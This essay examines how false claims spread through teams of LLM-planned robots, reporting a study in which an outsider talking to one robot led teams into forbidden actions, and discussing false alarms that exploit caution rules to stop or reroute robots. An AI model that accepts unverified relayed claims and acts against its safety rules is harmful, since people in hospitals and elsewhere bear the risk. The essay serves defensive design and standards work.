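When one robot passes a false claim to another, the second robot may not know who first made it. A robot that distrusts a visitor may still trust a colleague that repeats what the visitor said. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, using teams of up to nine simulated robots with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o or Qwen3-235B as planners. In one kind of attack, an outsider who could talk to only one robot tried to get the whole team to act unsafely, for example by leaving its patrol zone or photographing patients.

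The result depended heavily on how the robots communicated. When they messaged each other directly, the first robot passed on the outsider's claim and at least one other robot accepted it in 92.9% of cases, even though the robots' prompts included safety rules. When the robots reported to a central planner that assigned their work, this happened in 30.4% of cases. False claims also spread less easily in a task where robots had to inspect items before handing them over, apparently because the robots needed evidence for each decision.

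The researchers then added a gate that checks a claim's source and evidence before other robots can reuse it. The gate cut the share of trials that ended in a violation from 70.0% to 36.6%. The study mostly concerned forbidden actions rather than false facts about the surroundings. Two of its three models were already old when it came out, so newer planners may behave differently.

Engineers of connected vehicles have worked on a similar problem for much longer. Connected cars can broadcast their position, speed and direction several times a second, and European standards also define a message that warns of slippery roads. Each message carries a digital signature, which shows that an enrolled vehicle sent it but not that its contents are true. So the receiving car also runs misbehaviour detection, software that checks whether a reported position is physically possible, fits the sender's last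 message, and agrees with the car's own radar and cameras. Cars can report a suspicious sender to a central authority, which can withdraw the sender's signing certificate.

These checks work better for claims about position than for claims about friction. A car's radar can often confirm that another car is where it claims to be, but a car, like the hospital robot, can't measure a slippery patch until its tyres are on it. Repeated false claims are easier to trace in a hospital, though. Connected cars regularly change their identifiers to protect drivers' privacy, which makes it harder to link a series of false claims to one sender. A hospital's robots can keep permanent identities, and the hospital can compare each robot's past reports with what other robots later found.

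Withdrawing trust after a false claim doesn't help the first robot that slides. It also creates a new way to attack, because a compromised robot can accuse honest ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fleet should assume some of its members are compromised and require several independent measurements before accepting a claim.

The measurements have to be independent. If five robots report a dry corridor but four copied the entry from the shared map, the hospital has only one measurement. The software should count only robots that have braked in the corridor since the last cleaning, and discount those whose tyres differ from the receiving robot's. At three in the morning there may be no such robots, and the receiving robot must then rely on its own test or its worst-floor limit.

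### When caution does the harm

The one-way rule lets anybody slow a robot down, and some people will exploit this. Steinberg and Gal, whose false alarms stopped simulated robots, point out that repeated alarms can also tire the people a robot calls for help, who may learn to ignore it. Telling the models to distrust warnings made them ignore real ones too, so Steinberg and Gal recommend measures outside the language model, such as recognising speakers' voices before transcription and hardware that can stop the robot independently. They didn't test any of these measures.

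The worst-floor limit mostly solves this problem for floors. A robot that already drives as if the floor were very slippery loses nothing from a false warning that the floor is wet, as long as warnings can slow it down but not stop it. A false report of a gas leak is harder to contain, because slowing down doesn't make a robot safer in a gas leak.

Caution can also send a robot somewhere it shouldn't be. If the planner avoids any corridor reported as wet, an attacker can send the robot into the east corridor by reporting the west one as wet. The one-way rule allows this because avoiding a wet corridor looks cautious. Designers can reduce this risk by letting unchecked warnings change the robot's speed but not its route.

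For some claims, such as the temperature of a vaccine box or the weight of a fragile box, neither a higher nor a lower value is safe to assume, so the one-way rule can't be applied. The robot needs a measurement or a person instead.

Stopping isn't always safe either. A robot that stops in a fire exit blocks people trying to leave. One that stops on a 1-in-12 ramp will slide if its coefficient of friction with the surface is below about 0.083. A two-legged robot will fall if it freezes halfway through a step. Engineers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. For a car in a fast lane, that may mean driving on to the hard shoulder.

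Whether a robot should stop also depends on what it is carrying. Stopping is worth it if

chance of an accident × cost of the accident > cost of stopping

If a collision would be 1,000 times as bad as a late delivery of linen, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 0.1%. If the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre and a collision would be only 20 times as bad as the delay, the threshold is 5%. A fixed rule that always prefers stopping would work for the linen but would often stop the blood delivery when the robot should continue. An attacker who knows this can target the delivery whose delay would do the most harm, so robots making urgent deliveries need a person who can quickly confirm or dismiss a warning.

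### What standards and law require

Current rules address parts of this problem, mainly through requirements for stopping, speed and force. ISO 3691-4:2023, which covers driverless industrial trucks, requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop within its detection range. This is the same condition as the delivery robot's 1.0 m, so the protection depends on which floor the manufacturer uses to test the brakes. The standard also excludes trucks that work in public areas, which may include hospital corridors full of visitors.

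The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, includes most of ISO/TS 15066, including speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows down as a person gets closer. It also adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. The stopping distance of a robot arm bolted to the floor depends on its brakes and load, so a wet floor makes no difference. A wheeled robot's stopping distance also depends on its grip on the floor, so speed and separation monitoring will use the wrong distance if the assumed grip is wrong.

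In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Both require mobile machines to slow down and stop safely on all the ground conditions and slopes the manufacturer allows. A manufacturer that allows wet floors therefore has to design the robot to stop safely on them, whatever the cleaning log contains. If the manufacturer's instructions exclude wet floors, the hospital depends on its records to keep the robot off them, and a false entry can do harm.

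The new regulation adds requirements that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, and that manufacturers protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. These requirements plainly cover someone who breaks into the robot's software and changes its friction setting. It is less clear whether they cover a cleaner who mistakenly types "dry" into a hospital's log, or a visitor who says it aloud. None of these rules appears to specify how a robot should treat an unverified statement about its surroundings.

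Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory for the safety of AI-driven machines, argue that existing standards treat safety as a mechanical matter of preventing forceful collisions. They add that the EU's AI Act counts most advanced robots as high-risk, but that nobody has good technical methods for meeting its requirements on monitoring, robustness and cybersecurity. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives developers more time to find such methods, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

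For the wet floor, though, the mechanical approach leaves the manufacturer with much less data to protect. A cleaning log that can raise the robot's speed is arguably safety-critical data, so the manufacturer has to protect it and every account that can edit it. If the robot keeps to a speed limit set for the worst floor, and the log can't raise that limit, a false entry no longer affects the robot's stopping distance.
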